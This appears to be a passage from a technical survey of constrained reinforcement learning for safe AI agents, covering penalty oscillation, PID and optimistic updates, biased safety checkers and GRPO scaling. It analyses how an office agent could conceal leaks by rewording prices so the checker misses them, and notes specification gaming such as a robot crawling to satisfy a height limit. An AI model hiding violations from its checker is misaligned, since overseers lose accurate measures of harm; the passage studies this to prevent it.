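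The proxy point cannot be found from the scores alone. Moskovitz and colleagues first located it by measuring quality throughout ten training runs, and later by searching within a single run, which still required regular quality measurements. Doing the same for a safety limit would require labelling true harm in rollouts from several stages of training. If measured cost and true harm diverge as soon as training begins, there is no useful stopping point, and the checker itself needs repair.

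## Why the penalty for violations swings during training

Even with an accurate checker, measured cost may never settle at the budget during training. It rises above the budget, falls well below it and rises again, and the multiplier λ swings too, with a delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. The policy keeps breaking the limit if λ changes too slowly, and becomes overcautious if λ changes too aggressively.

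The delay comes from the dual update, which makes λ a running total of past violations, so λ keeps rising until measured cost is back at the budget. By then λ is too high, and cost continues to fall. Han's running average of batches adds some further delay.

### Overshoot in a toy model

Let x be the distance of measured cost above the budget, and let y be the distance of λ above its balance point, the value at which cost would stay where it is. A high λ pushes cost down, and a high cost pushes λ up:

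x′ = x − a·y

y′ = y + b·x

Here x′ and y′ are the values one step later, a is the strength of the policy's response to λ, and b is the step size of the dual update. The units are arbitrary. The table uses a = b = 0.5 and starts with cost one unit above the budget and λ at its balance point. The two columns on the right include a correction that the next part explains.

| Step | Cost, x | Multiplier, y | Cost with K = 1 | Running total with K = 1 |
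|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | −0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −2.17 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 8 | −2.06 | −1.31 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

At step 3, cost is almost back at the budget, but λ is 1.38 above its balance point and still rising. By step 7, λ is roughly back at its balance point, but cost is 2.17 below the budget, more than twice its initial distance. The combined size of the two deviations, √(x² + y²), grows by a factor of √(1 + ab) = √1.25 ≈ 1.118 each step.

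That factor is above 1 for any positive step sizes, so smaller steps slow the growth without stopping it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) derives the same result for a more general version of the problem. But if the policy's step uses the new value of λ instead of the old one, the factor is exactly 1, and the swings stay the same size.

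Real training differs from the model in two ways. Neither λ nor a count of violations can fall below zero, so the swings cannot grow forever. The reward and cost functions are also curved, which can damp the swings.

### Reacting to the current violation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the dual update is what engineers call integral control, a correction based on accumulated error. In a simulated four-legged robot, they saw the lag of a quarter of a cycle between cost and λ that is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They added two terms:

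λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × total past excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The *proportional* term responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The *integral* term is the ordinary running total. Training still needs it because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the budget, but the right λ is usually not zero. The *derivative* term raises the penalty when cost is increasing, even if cost is still within the budget. The method is called PID control, after the initials of the three terms.

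In the toy model, a proportional term replaces the penalty y with y + Kx, so the first equation becomes x′ = x − a(y + Kx). Each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − aK + ab), so they die out only if K is larger than b. For K = 1, the factor is √0.75 ≈ 0.866 and the swings die out. At K = 2, cost dips below the budget once and returns without further swings. Above K = 4.25, the correction is so strong that cost jumps from one side of the budget to the other by ever larger amounts.

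Stooke and colleagues found swings, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym robot tasks they trained with the ordinary update. Adding a proportional term shrank most of the swings to the level of the noise, and rewards stayed high over a wide range of K_I values. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on one of the button-pressing tasks.

Speeding up the ordinary update also reduced the swings in cost, but it made the penalty jump between extremes, which lowered rewards. The toy model partly explains this. If λ starts too low, the first swing in cost is roughly √(a/b) times the shortfall. A larger b therefore shrinks the swing in cost, while λ swings just as far and more often.

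These results are for a single limit, but an office agent might have separate limits for leaks, deletions and unauthorised messages. *LOCU* (2026) tested similar PID settings on a task with several constraints, where each policy update affects all the costs. Only a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

### When the average policy meets the budget and the final one breaks it

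Suppose the office agent alternates between two phases during training. In one, it answers every supplier and the checker flags 20% of its replies. In the other, it answers only 60% of suppliers and the checker flags nothing. If the phases are equally long, the agent answers 80% of suppliers on average and the flag rate for the two phases averages 10%, which meets a budget of 0.10.

A developer could get those averages by saving every version of the policy and choosing one at random for each task. But developers normally deploy the final version, which either breaks the budget or refuses 40% of suppliers. Averaging the weights of the saved networks doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network may not match their average behaviour.

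The standard theory of these alternating updates guarantees only that the average converges. A stronger property, *last-iterate convergence*, means the policy itself approaches the best policy within the budget. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a simulated walker that has a height limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The average hid these swings because the runs were out of step with one another.

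Their method uses *optimistic* updates, which predict the next gradient by doubling the current one and subtracting the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2Ĉ_now − Ĉ_previous − d))

If the measured cost has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20 and the budget is 0.10, the ordinary update with η = 0.5 raises λ by 0.05. The optimistic update leaves λ unchanged, because another drop of the same size would bring the cost down to the budget.

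ReLOAD applies the same correction to the policy's value estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for an idealised version of the problem, but not for neural networks. They tested ReLOAD on five robot control tasks, chosen because ordinary training oscillates on them. It scored higher than ordinary updates, PID control and a fixed multiplier on a measure that deducts violations from reward. In one task, a walking robot learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it under a height limit.

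They also prove that making only one of the two sides optimistic is not always enough. This seems to conflict with the success of PID control, which changes only the multiplier. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, study a more general update in which the designer chooses the weight ω on the latest change in cost:

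λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ_now − d) + ω(Ĉ_now − Ĉ_previous))

Over many steps, the changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the initial cost, so the last term acts as a proportional term as long as λ stays above zero. The standard optimistic update sets ω equal to η, which corresponds roughly to K = b in the toy model, where the swings neither grow nor shrink. A larger ω damps them. The two results are compatible if the proportional term must be strong enough to damp the swings.

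Li and colleagues tested an optimistic multiplier on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to make training with an ordinary multiplier unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and earned a higher reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. This shows that the method can help a language model under difficult settings, but not how often typical settings cause instability. The cost model that supplied the training signal also scored the final responses, so the experiment gives no evidence about true harm.

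*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews another way to obtain last-iterate convergence, which is to add a small penalty on the size of λ. The penalty damps the swings by continually pulling λ towards zero. If the balance point is above zero, the pull also leaves cost slightly above the budget, so the designer has to keep the pull weak or set a stricter budget.

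### Penalties that depend on the size or slope of the violation

An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. With a coefficient c, the effective weight on cost becomes λ + c × excess, so it rises as soon as a violation appears and falls as the violation shrinks. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this is equivalent to PI control (PID without the derivative term) when the limit is an exact target. For an upper limit, the two methods can take different paths, but they settle at the same solutions.

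The equivalence holds when the policy takes one gradient step for each update of λ. With several steps, which is common in reinforcement learning, it holds only for the first. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit quadratic penalty in that case. They also prove that a large enough coefficient removes oscillation near a solution, but that one that is too large can slow training, so the coefficient still needs tuning.

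A single multiplier for the whole policy penalises a violation equally in every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to output a separate multiplier, λ, for each state, so that a robot faces a higher penalty near an obstacle than in open space. Such a network can make the swings worse, because raising λ in one dangerous state also raises it in similar but safe states, and because the network can forget the penalty for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting it.

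Their method, ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty and changes how the network learns. It calculates a target for each state, max(0, λ + ρ × predicted cost), where ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, and trains the network to match those targets. On eight robot tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian also reduced the swings but often lowered reward. When Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but went back to ordinary updates for the network, the swings increased, so the targets account for part of the improvement.

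Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adjust the penalty to how quickly cost responds to a change in the policy. If a small change in the network's weights alters cost a great deal, a strong correction is likely to overshoot. If cost barely responds, a weak correction leaves the policy in violation for a long time. The effective multiplier is:

λ + α × excess / (slope² + ε)

The slope is the length of the gradient of cost with respect to the network's weights, α sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With an excess of 0.2 and α = 0.5, a slope of 2 adds 0.025 to the penalty, while a slope of 0.5 adds 0.4. The correction is zero when the cost is within the budget.

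CSPO met the cost limit on all nine robot tasks in the main comparison, and on the four navigation tasks it got a higher reward than any other method that also met the limit. Some of these leads were small. On one navigation task, its reward was 23.8, against 23.1 for an augmented Lagrangian, and the margins of error overlap. On the HalfCheetah running task, its reward was 2,008, well below the 2,798 of PID control, which also met the limit.

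Belouadah and colleagues also report how often each method exceeded the limit after the first 30% of training, and how long it took to recover. These measures show swings that a final average can hide. The researchers warn that CSPO needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when violations are rare or abrupt. A checker that flags a few replies in a thousand would create that difficulty.

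### Automatic updates compared with a fixed penalty

The simplest way to stop λ from swinging is to keep it constant, but the right value is hard to choose, as a small example from Li and colleagues shows. A model chooses between two answers, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0, and the limit allows the first answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives the first answer 30% of the time, and a mild penalty discourages drift from that model. The correct λ is 1. Their formula for the best policy implies that a λ of 0.9 would raise the first answer's share to 76%, and a λ of 1.1 would lower it to about 5%.

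Without the drift penalty, no fixed multiplier would work. Below 1, the model would always give the first answer, and above 1 it never would. At exactly 1, both answers would score the same, so nothing would hold the share at 30%. Language model training usually includes a drift penalty, so fixed multipliers are more practical there than this argument alone suggests.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) measured this sensitivity on eight robot tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each. The best value depended heavily on the task and on the limit. For a hopping robot, tightening the limit reduced reward a lot when the allowed cost was below about 25 or above 300, but much less in between.

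They then chose two cost limits per task and compared the ordinary dual update, PID control and the fixed value they took from their curves for each limit. The table shows the counts of results over the 16 combinations of task and limit. In one combination, no method met the limit.

| Method | Highest reward within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary dual update | 7 | 4 |
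| PID control | 6 | 7 |

The automatic updates did at least as well as the fixed values overall, though neither was consistently better. However, the fixed values were not the best available. Spoor and colleagues read them off smoothed curves, and on one task with a limit of 25, the chosen value led to a cost of only 4.75. Some failures also exceeded the limit only slightly, such as a cost of 25.48 against a limit of 25.

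The study is also weak evidence against PID control. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with no derivative term and a proportional weight of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used weights of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments. The two programs may scale costs differently, but with a weight at least 2,500 times smaller, the proportional term probably did little damping. Results for PID control also vary widely between papers. On apparently the same navigation task, with a cost limit of 25, it earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8 in Spoor and colleagues' runs, but only 6.4 at a cost of 25.1 in Belouadah and colleagues'.

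Fixed penalties still have advantages. They make results easier to reproduce, and training at several values shows how much reward is lost for each reduction in cost, which a single run with a budget cannot show. They also suit limits near zero, where one large penalty may be enough. But the full set of fixed values took 250 runs per task, or about 5,750 hours of processor time, and the right value can change as the policy finds new ways to earn reward. A reasonable compromise is to find an approximate λ with automatic updates, then train several policies with fixed values around it and measure each one separately.

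### How swings encourage gaming and flattering reports

The higher λ is, the more the agent gains by hiding a unit of measured cost. If concealing a leak reduces the reward by 1 point, as in the earlier example, training would not favour concealment at a steady λ of 0.8. But if λ swings between 0.2 and 1.4, training favours concealment near every peak, even though the average is still 0.8.

When λ falls again, open violations score better than concealed ones, so the policy may stop concealing them. Concealment is more likely to persist if rewording barely reduces the reward or if the peaks in λ last a long time. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, because the policy cannot hide violations from the exact scoring in the robot simulations. If it is right, damping should help by lowering the peaks. In the toy model, adding the proportional term lowers the first peak in the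 penalty from 1.5 to 1.0 above the balance point.

Swings also let authors choose which result to report. If measured cost moves between 0% and 20% during training, stopping at a low point gives a policy well within a 10% budget. The value of λ would not reveal this choice, because in the toy model λ is close to its balance point when cost is lowest. The policy at that point may also be less useful. In a ball-catching game that Moskovitz and colleagues tested, the ordinary agent in some phases obeyed its limit on time spent in one part of the screen but ignored the balls that fell there.

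Random variation makes the chosen version look even better than it is. Suppose the flagged rate is steady at 10% and an author tests 20 saved versions of the policy on 200 rollouts each. The lowest of the 20 results would be about 6% on average, even though no version is better than the others. Testing the chosen version on new rollouts removes this error, but it doesn't correct for choosing a version at a real low point in a swing. The author should therefore also set the rule for choosing a version before training and publish the cost curve of every run.

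Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, which makes it harder to select a lucky moment. However, the average may be a combination of reward and cost that no single version of the agent achieves, as with the office agent that alternated between leaking and refusing.

None of these methods corrects a wrong cost function, because they all adjust the penalty according to the checker's readings. CSPO's correction, for example, follows the gradient of measured cost, which may point towards rewording leaks instead of preventing them. If the office agent reworded the prices in 40% of its replies and never pasted them, measured cost would be zero. The proportional, derivative and quadratic terms would then add nothing to the penalty, and λ would fall smoothly to zero while the leaks continued.

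## When the penalty is set from a biased checker

Constrained training uses a checker's scores in two ways. Within each group, the scores help decide which rollouts get higher advantages, so the checker must *rank* rollouts correctly. The dual update compares the average score with the budget, so the checker's *level* must also be right, meaning that its average score equals the true violation rate. Developers mostly choose checkers for their ranking, but Han shows that a checker with good ranking and the wrong level can push the multiplier λ far too high or switch it off. Han also finds that GRPO's advantage scaling can stop λ from having any effect.

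### The same order with a different average

Suppose a classifier gives two replies harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, an average of 0.30. Raising both numbers to the power 0.3 gives 0.50 and 0.81, an average of 0.66. Cubing them gives 0.001 and 0.125, an average of 0.06. The second reply ranks as more harmful in all three versions, so all three get the same score on any ranking metric. But if the budget for average harm is 0.10, the penalty weight λ rises under the first two versions and falls under the third.

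Han trained a model with two billion parameters that answers requests accompanied by images. Training used two budgets of 0.10, one for harmful help on harmful requests and one for refusals on harmless requests, each with its own multiplier. The checker ranked harmful responses well, giving a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 84–90% of the time. But on harmless requests, it assigned an average refusal probability of 0.18, while a separate language model judge found refusals in only 2% of the responses.

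### Where the multiplier comes to rest

Let h be the true rate of the event, b the checker's mean bias and ε the budget (d in the earlier formulas). The checker then reports h + b on average. Ignoring noise, the dual update is:

λ ← λ + η(h + b − ε), kept between 0 and a cap

The multiplier can come to rest in three ways:

- It settles between 0 and the cap only if h + b = ε, so the true rate is **ε − b**.
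- It stays at 0 if h + b is no higher than ε. The constraint is then switched off.
- It stays at the cap if h + b is no lower than ε. The cap then determines the strength of the penalty, and small changes to the budget do nothing.

The table applies this to a budget of 0.10 and a policy whose true rate would be 20% without a penalty.

| Mean bias b | Rate the budget enforces, ε − b | Result |
|---|---|---|
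| 0 | 0.10 | λ settles with a true rate of 10% |
| +0.04 | 0.06 | λ settles with a true rate of 6%, if the policy can reach it |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | λ settles with a true rate of 15% |
| −0.15 | 0.25 | λ stays at 0 and the true rate stays at 20% |
| +0.16 | −0.06 | λ climbs to the cap |

The last row is Han's refusal budget of 0.10. Meeting it would require a policy to refuse −6% of requests, which is impossible. Even a policy that never refused would have a reported rate of 0.16 if the bias stayed the same. A reported rate of 0.18 exceeds the budget by 0.08, which raises λ by 0.04 per step at η = 0.5, or 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In the experiment, λ reached about 2.8, although the judge found that the trained policy refused only 2% of harmless requests. At 0.04 per step, λ would have taken about 250 steps to reach its cap of 10.

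This mistaken penalty discouraged refusals on harmless requests, but it also affected harmful requests, where refusing is often right, because the policy uses the same parameters to answer both. With one form of training, the two budgets together lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 13.1% to 11.9%. On a larger model that already met the budget, the biased checker raised that rate from 3.7% to 4.7%.

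Han used Jev, a commercial model built to give probabilities as answers, to test the level of the scores separately from their ranking. Jev's average score was closer to the true rate. Han distorted Jev's scores without changing their order, and only where they were used in the penalty and the budget comparison.

| Scores used for the penalty and budget | λ for harm | Harmful responses, mean of three runs |
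|---|---|---|
| No budget | – | 11.0% |
| Raised to the power 0.3 (too high) | At the cap of 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | Settles | 7.5% |
| Corrected with labels | Settles | 5.8% |
| Cubed (too low) | 0 | 12.2% |

For each version, λ ended up the same way in all three runs. The inflated scores did not produce a more harmful policy than the unchanged ones, because a cap of 10 happened to impose a strong penalty. But the budget no longer had any effect, so a designer who wanted less harm would have had to change the cap. The cubed scores are more worrying, because measured cost looked fine while harm was no lower than without a budget.

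### How standardising cancels the multiplier

The second failure can occur even if the level is correct. On harmful requests, Han's base reward is 1 − p, where p is the checker's probability of harmful help. After the penalty, the reward is:

r = 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

If p̄ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation of p, the standard GRPO advantage is:

A = −(1 + λ)(p − p̄) / ((1 + λ)s) = −(p − p̄) / s

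The factor 1 + λ cancels, so the advantages are the same at λ = 0 and λ = 10. If measured cost stays above the budget, the dual update keeps raising λ, but this does not change how the policy is trained on harmful requests.

Han observed almost exactly this. With standard GRPO, λ rose to 3.2–4.7 while the estimated harm rate stayed at 0.15–0.21. The final policies gave harmful responses to 10.2% of test requests, compared with 8.9% without a budget. (In these runs the penalty used corrected scores and the base reward used the original ones, so the cancellation was not exact. A higher λ could change which version of the score mattered more, but it could not make the advantages larger overall.)

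### One violation in a group of eight

The office agent's task reward does not include the measured cost, so λ does not always cancel. But the division still changes its effect. Girgis and colleagues express the usual GRPO advantage as a combination of standardised task reward and standardised cost. The effective weight on the cost is:

λσ_C / σ_S

σ_C is the standard deviation of the costs, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the penalised rewards. The task reward's effective weight has the same denominator, σ_S, so changing λ changes both weights.

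Suppose eight replies to the supplier all contain both requested facts, and one also leaks prices. For results of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of ones in a group of G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this standard deviation is also the strength of the group's training signal. In this example, σ_C is √7/8, or about 0.33, and σ_S is 0.33λ. The effective weight is therefore 1 for every positive λ, so the leaking reply has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38, whether λ is 0.01 or 10.

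Now suppose only four of the eight replies are useful, including the one that leaks. The last two columns show the leaking reply's advantage under ordinary GRPO and under the remedy described below.

| λ | σ_S | Effective weight on task reward | Effective weight on cost | Leak's advantage, ordinary GRPO | Leak's advantage, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.07 | +0.84 | +0.74 |
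| 1 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.68 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 0.16 | 1.05 | −2.62 | −25.46 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 mainly weakens the agent's incentive to do the task. It cuts the task reward's effective weight by 85% but increases the cost's effective weight by only about half.

Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each part first:

A = standardised task reward − λ × standardised cost

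The weight on standardised cost is now exactly λ. In the experiments, the weights on the reward and all the costs must also add up to 1, which prevents advantages as extreme as −25.

If none of the eight replies leaks, every cost is 0 and so is σ_C. With the usual small constant in the denominator, every reply's cost advantage is then 0, so the group trains the agent only on the task reward, whatever λ is. At a leak rate of 10%, about 43% of groups of eight contain no leak (0.9⁸). At 1%, about 92% contain none, so under a strict budget very few groups provide any training signal about leaks.

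### Results of standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues first tested the remedy on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each type of violation had a budget of 1%. With ordinary GRPO, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. In tests with fixed weights, even a lava weight of 0.01 removed nearly all visits to lava, much as we would expect from the group of eight useful replies. Standardising separately let the agent use its small budget, and results varied less between runs.

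They then trained a driving model with three billion parameters to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, with a target of 99% for each. A combined score gives zero to any scene with a serious violation. Standardising separately raised this score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes, and from 0.436 to 0.516 on synthetic scenes where the car starts in a bad position. Under ordinary GRPO, the multiplier for staying on the road nearly reached its maximum, but compliance stayed below target.

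The improvement came with a drop in progress along the route, from 0.868 to 0.796 on real scenes. Compliance with staying on the road was still only 93%. An older constrained method with a separate critic network scored 0.737 on real scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones, so the remedy improves GRPO but is not clearly better than other methods.

The third test rewarded short answers to school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. One comparison method was *GDPO* (2026), which also standardises each reward separately but does not adjust a multiplier to meet a limit.

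| Model size | Ordinary GRPO with constraints | Standardised separately | *GDPO* | Target for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 75% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 95% |

The constrained policies met these targets on their training problems but not on the test problems. At seven billion parameters, the more accurate policy also wrote longer answers, at 257 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 120. The constraint was meant to stop the policy from giving up accuracy for brevity, and it did. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses the same combination in visual reasoning and explains that fixed weights lead to a single compromise, with no way to enforce the thresholds.

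Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Within a single group, ordinary GRPO keeps the Lagrangian's balance between reward and cost because it divides both by the same number, though it distorts how strongly each group counts. Standardising reward and cost separately changes that balance. The weight on an unscaled cost becomes λ/σ_C, which is 3.0λ when one reply in eight leaks but 2λ when four in eight do.

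According to Bay and Yearick, dividing by the standard deviation in large groups makes training increase 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. If the same change applies to cost, cutting leaks from 2% to 1% on one task counts about four times as much as cutting them from 51% to 50% on another, although both changes lower average cost equally. The effect is weaker in groups of eight, because rare violations are missing from most groups. The dual update still compares the plain average with the budget, so the policy and the multiplier are updated using slightly different measures of cost.

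### Correcting the level and keeping the order

Han's *two-channel constrained GRPO* corrects both failures. The base reward keeps the original scores, because they distinguish finely between responses to the same request. The penalty and the budget comparison use corrected scores. The method computes advantages either without dividing by the standard deviation or with separate standardisation, so that λ affects the policy.

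To correct the scores, Han used a language model judge to label responses to the training requests. A mapping then replaces each score with the event's observed rate among responses with similar scores, without reversing the order of any two scores. For example, if 2% of responses with refusal scores near 0.18 are refusals, the mapping changes 0.18 to 0.02. About 200 labels per question reduced the mean bias to around 0.01.

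Such a mapping gives many nearby scores the same value, so it should not go into the base reward. When Han used it there as well, with Jev as the checker, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

The table gives the share of harmful responses on about 1,030 adversarial test requests, averaged over three runs. The starting model's share was 17.1%.

| How training scales advantages | No budget | Budget with original scores | Budget with corrected scores |
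|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the penalised reward (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Skip the division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardise reward and cost separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | **4.8%** |

Without a budget, the first and third methods are the same. The correction therefore accounts for a fall from 7.6% to 4.8%, but it failed completely under standard GRPO. The reduction from 8.9% to 4.8% appeared in every run. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training or calibration, harmful responses fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

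Simpler repairs worked less well than the full correction. In one set of runs without the division, the full correction gave 7.1%, while removing the refusal budget gave 9.0%. Raising the refusal budget to 0.26, which arithmetically cancels the bias of +0.16, gave 9.5%. Neither change corrects the harm scores, which were much too low early in training.

Tightening the budget also reduced harm somewhat. With Jev's unchanged scores, budgets of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 led to harmful response rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% in single runs. Under the loosest budget, λ rose to 0.98 at first but returned to zero once the policy met the limit, and the harmful response rate ended close to the 12.2% reached without a budget.

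The same judge supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the correction could have been biased towards that judge's scores. But when Han fitted the mapping to labels from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, a difference within the noise. The results still come from one small policy trained for 80 steps.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses separately standardised rewards and costs to train robot arms. The policy is trained inside a model that predicts future video frames, and a small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. In the main simulated test, the policies completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best alternative. On real robots, the figures were 70% and 36%, from ten trials of each of five tasks.

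The collision predictor distinguished dangerous steps from safe ones well, with ranking scores of 91–97%, but *SafeDojo* does not report whether the predicted probabilities matched real collision rates. For one selected policy, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2, but the paper says this does not establish that the policy meets the original limit in deployment. In the main simulated test, the trained policies hit an obstacle in about 27% of episodes. That rate is not directly comparable with an average of the 16 riskiest steps, so a budget of 0.2 does not correspond to a clear collision rate.

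Adjusting the multiplier λ during training also contributed little to these results. Holding it constant lowered safe completion on one task from 48% to 46%. The starting value mattered far more. Safe completion was 58% when λ started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted 20–100 updates, and when costs are 0.1 below the budget, each update lowers λ by only 0.005.

### When the policy changes after calibration

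A checker's bias can change during training even if its error rates do not, because the bias also depends on the harm rate. The earlier checker misses 20% of harmful rollouts and flags 5% of harmless ones. When the true harm rate is h, it reports a rate of 0.05 + 0.75h, which is a bias of 0.05 − 0.25h. The reported rate is therefore 2.5 percentage points too low when the true rate is 30%, and 3.75 points too high when the true rate is 5%.

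A mapping fitted only to the starting policy can make this worse. If 30% of that policy's rollouts are harmful, then 87% of flagged rollouts and 8.3% of unflagged ones are harmful, and the mapping assigns these values as probabilities of harm. Once training has reduced the harm rate to 5%, the mapping still assigns 8.3% to each unflagged rollout, so the estimated harm rate is 15%. Even a policy with no harmful rollouts would have an estimated harm rate of 12%, above a budget of 0.10, so λ would rise to its cap.

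*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that allows for a changing harm rate. In terms of the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f, it is:

h = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

At 5% harm, the checker reports 0.0875, and the formula correctly returns 0.05. But the formula works only if m and f stay the same, and a policy's new behaviour can change both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two judges distinguished correct from incorrect answers by two language models. With the same judge on biology questions, the denominator 1 − m − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's calibration to both could reverse which model appeared better. A small denominator also magnifies calibration errors, because the formula divides by it.

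Han reduced the problem by collecting labels for responses from throughout an earlier, unconstrained run, so that the mapping covered more than the starting policy. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of that run. The harm bias averaged only −0.02, so an audit of the average alone would have missed an early underestimate of 0.24.

In one later run with the corrected scores, Han labelled every training response. From step 20 on, the estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates. This is good evidence that the calibration lasted through a short run, although an error of 0.03 is almost a third of a 0.10 budget. Over the last 20 steps, the labelled harm rate was 3.2%, far below the 10% expected if λ had settled. λ was probably still falling when training stopped, so the harm rate might have risen in a longer run.

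In a larger test, on mathematics training, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated a model judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then left it unchanged. On 25,600 answers that their policy produced during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the observed success rates by 0.074 on average, about half the error of an ordinary readout from a model of the same size. But on problems the starting model mostly failed, the judge predicted a 28% success rate when the true rate was 17%. The same error of 0.11 in a safety score would exceed a budget of 0.10.

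Recalibration during training needs labels from an independent source. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image model trained in five rounds, with a judge updated between rounds on its own labels. Each update briefly improved the judge's agreement with an outside panel, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

### Bias is not gaming

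In Han's refusal example, the policy rarely refused harmless requests, but the checker overstated those refusals from the start, so the dual update raised the wrong penalty even though the policy had not exploited the checker. Labelling a sample of ordinary responses can reveal this kind of bias, and a mapping can correct it.

Gaming changes the kind of behaviour behind a given score, so an old mapping can quickly become wrong. The office agent in the earlier example starts with pasted leaks in 30% of its replies and reworded leaks, which the checker misses, in 2%. A calibrated mapping would assign a cost of 1 to flagged replies and 0.029 to unflagged ones, because 2 of every 70 unflagged replies leak. If the policy then switches to rewording prices in 40% of its replies, the estimated average cost is 0.029, well within a budget of 0.10. Further adjusting the scores cannot separate reworded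 leaks from clean replies, because the checker gives both the same score.

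## How far automatic penalties teach agents to keep rules

If a checker catches every violation, a simple penalty can teach an agent to keep rules it would gain from breaking. The best evidence comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, in which Shen trained a four-billion-parameter language model. A program recorded every violation exactly, and the agent could not use its tools to alter that program.

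### Tasks where breaking a rule pays

A *reward-context conflict* exists when an agent can complete a task within the rules, but some violation earns a higher task reward than any strategy that follows them. "Context" means whatever determines what the agent may do, such as permissions and earlier instructions. In the API tasks, for example, the agent has to complete a list of jobs before a deadline, either locally or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service doesn't enforce the limit, and the agent can finish more jobs by exceeding it.

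Shen certifies each conflict by running two reference solutions through the agent's own tools. One must complete the task within the rules, and the other must break a rule and score higher than any rule-abiding solution could. If the best rule-abiding score is hard to find, an upper limit on it is enough. For API tasks, this upper limit can be calculated by ignoring the required job order and each account's capacity, while keeping the deadline and the request limit. Ignoring constraints can only raise the best possible score, so no rule-abiding solution can beat the result.

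Let V_s be the highest task reward available with a violation and V_c the highest available without one. The earlier condition for a yes-or-no penalty λ to favour keeping the rules is then:

λ > V_s − V_c

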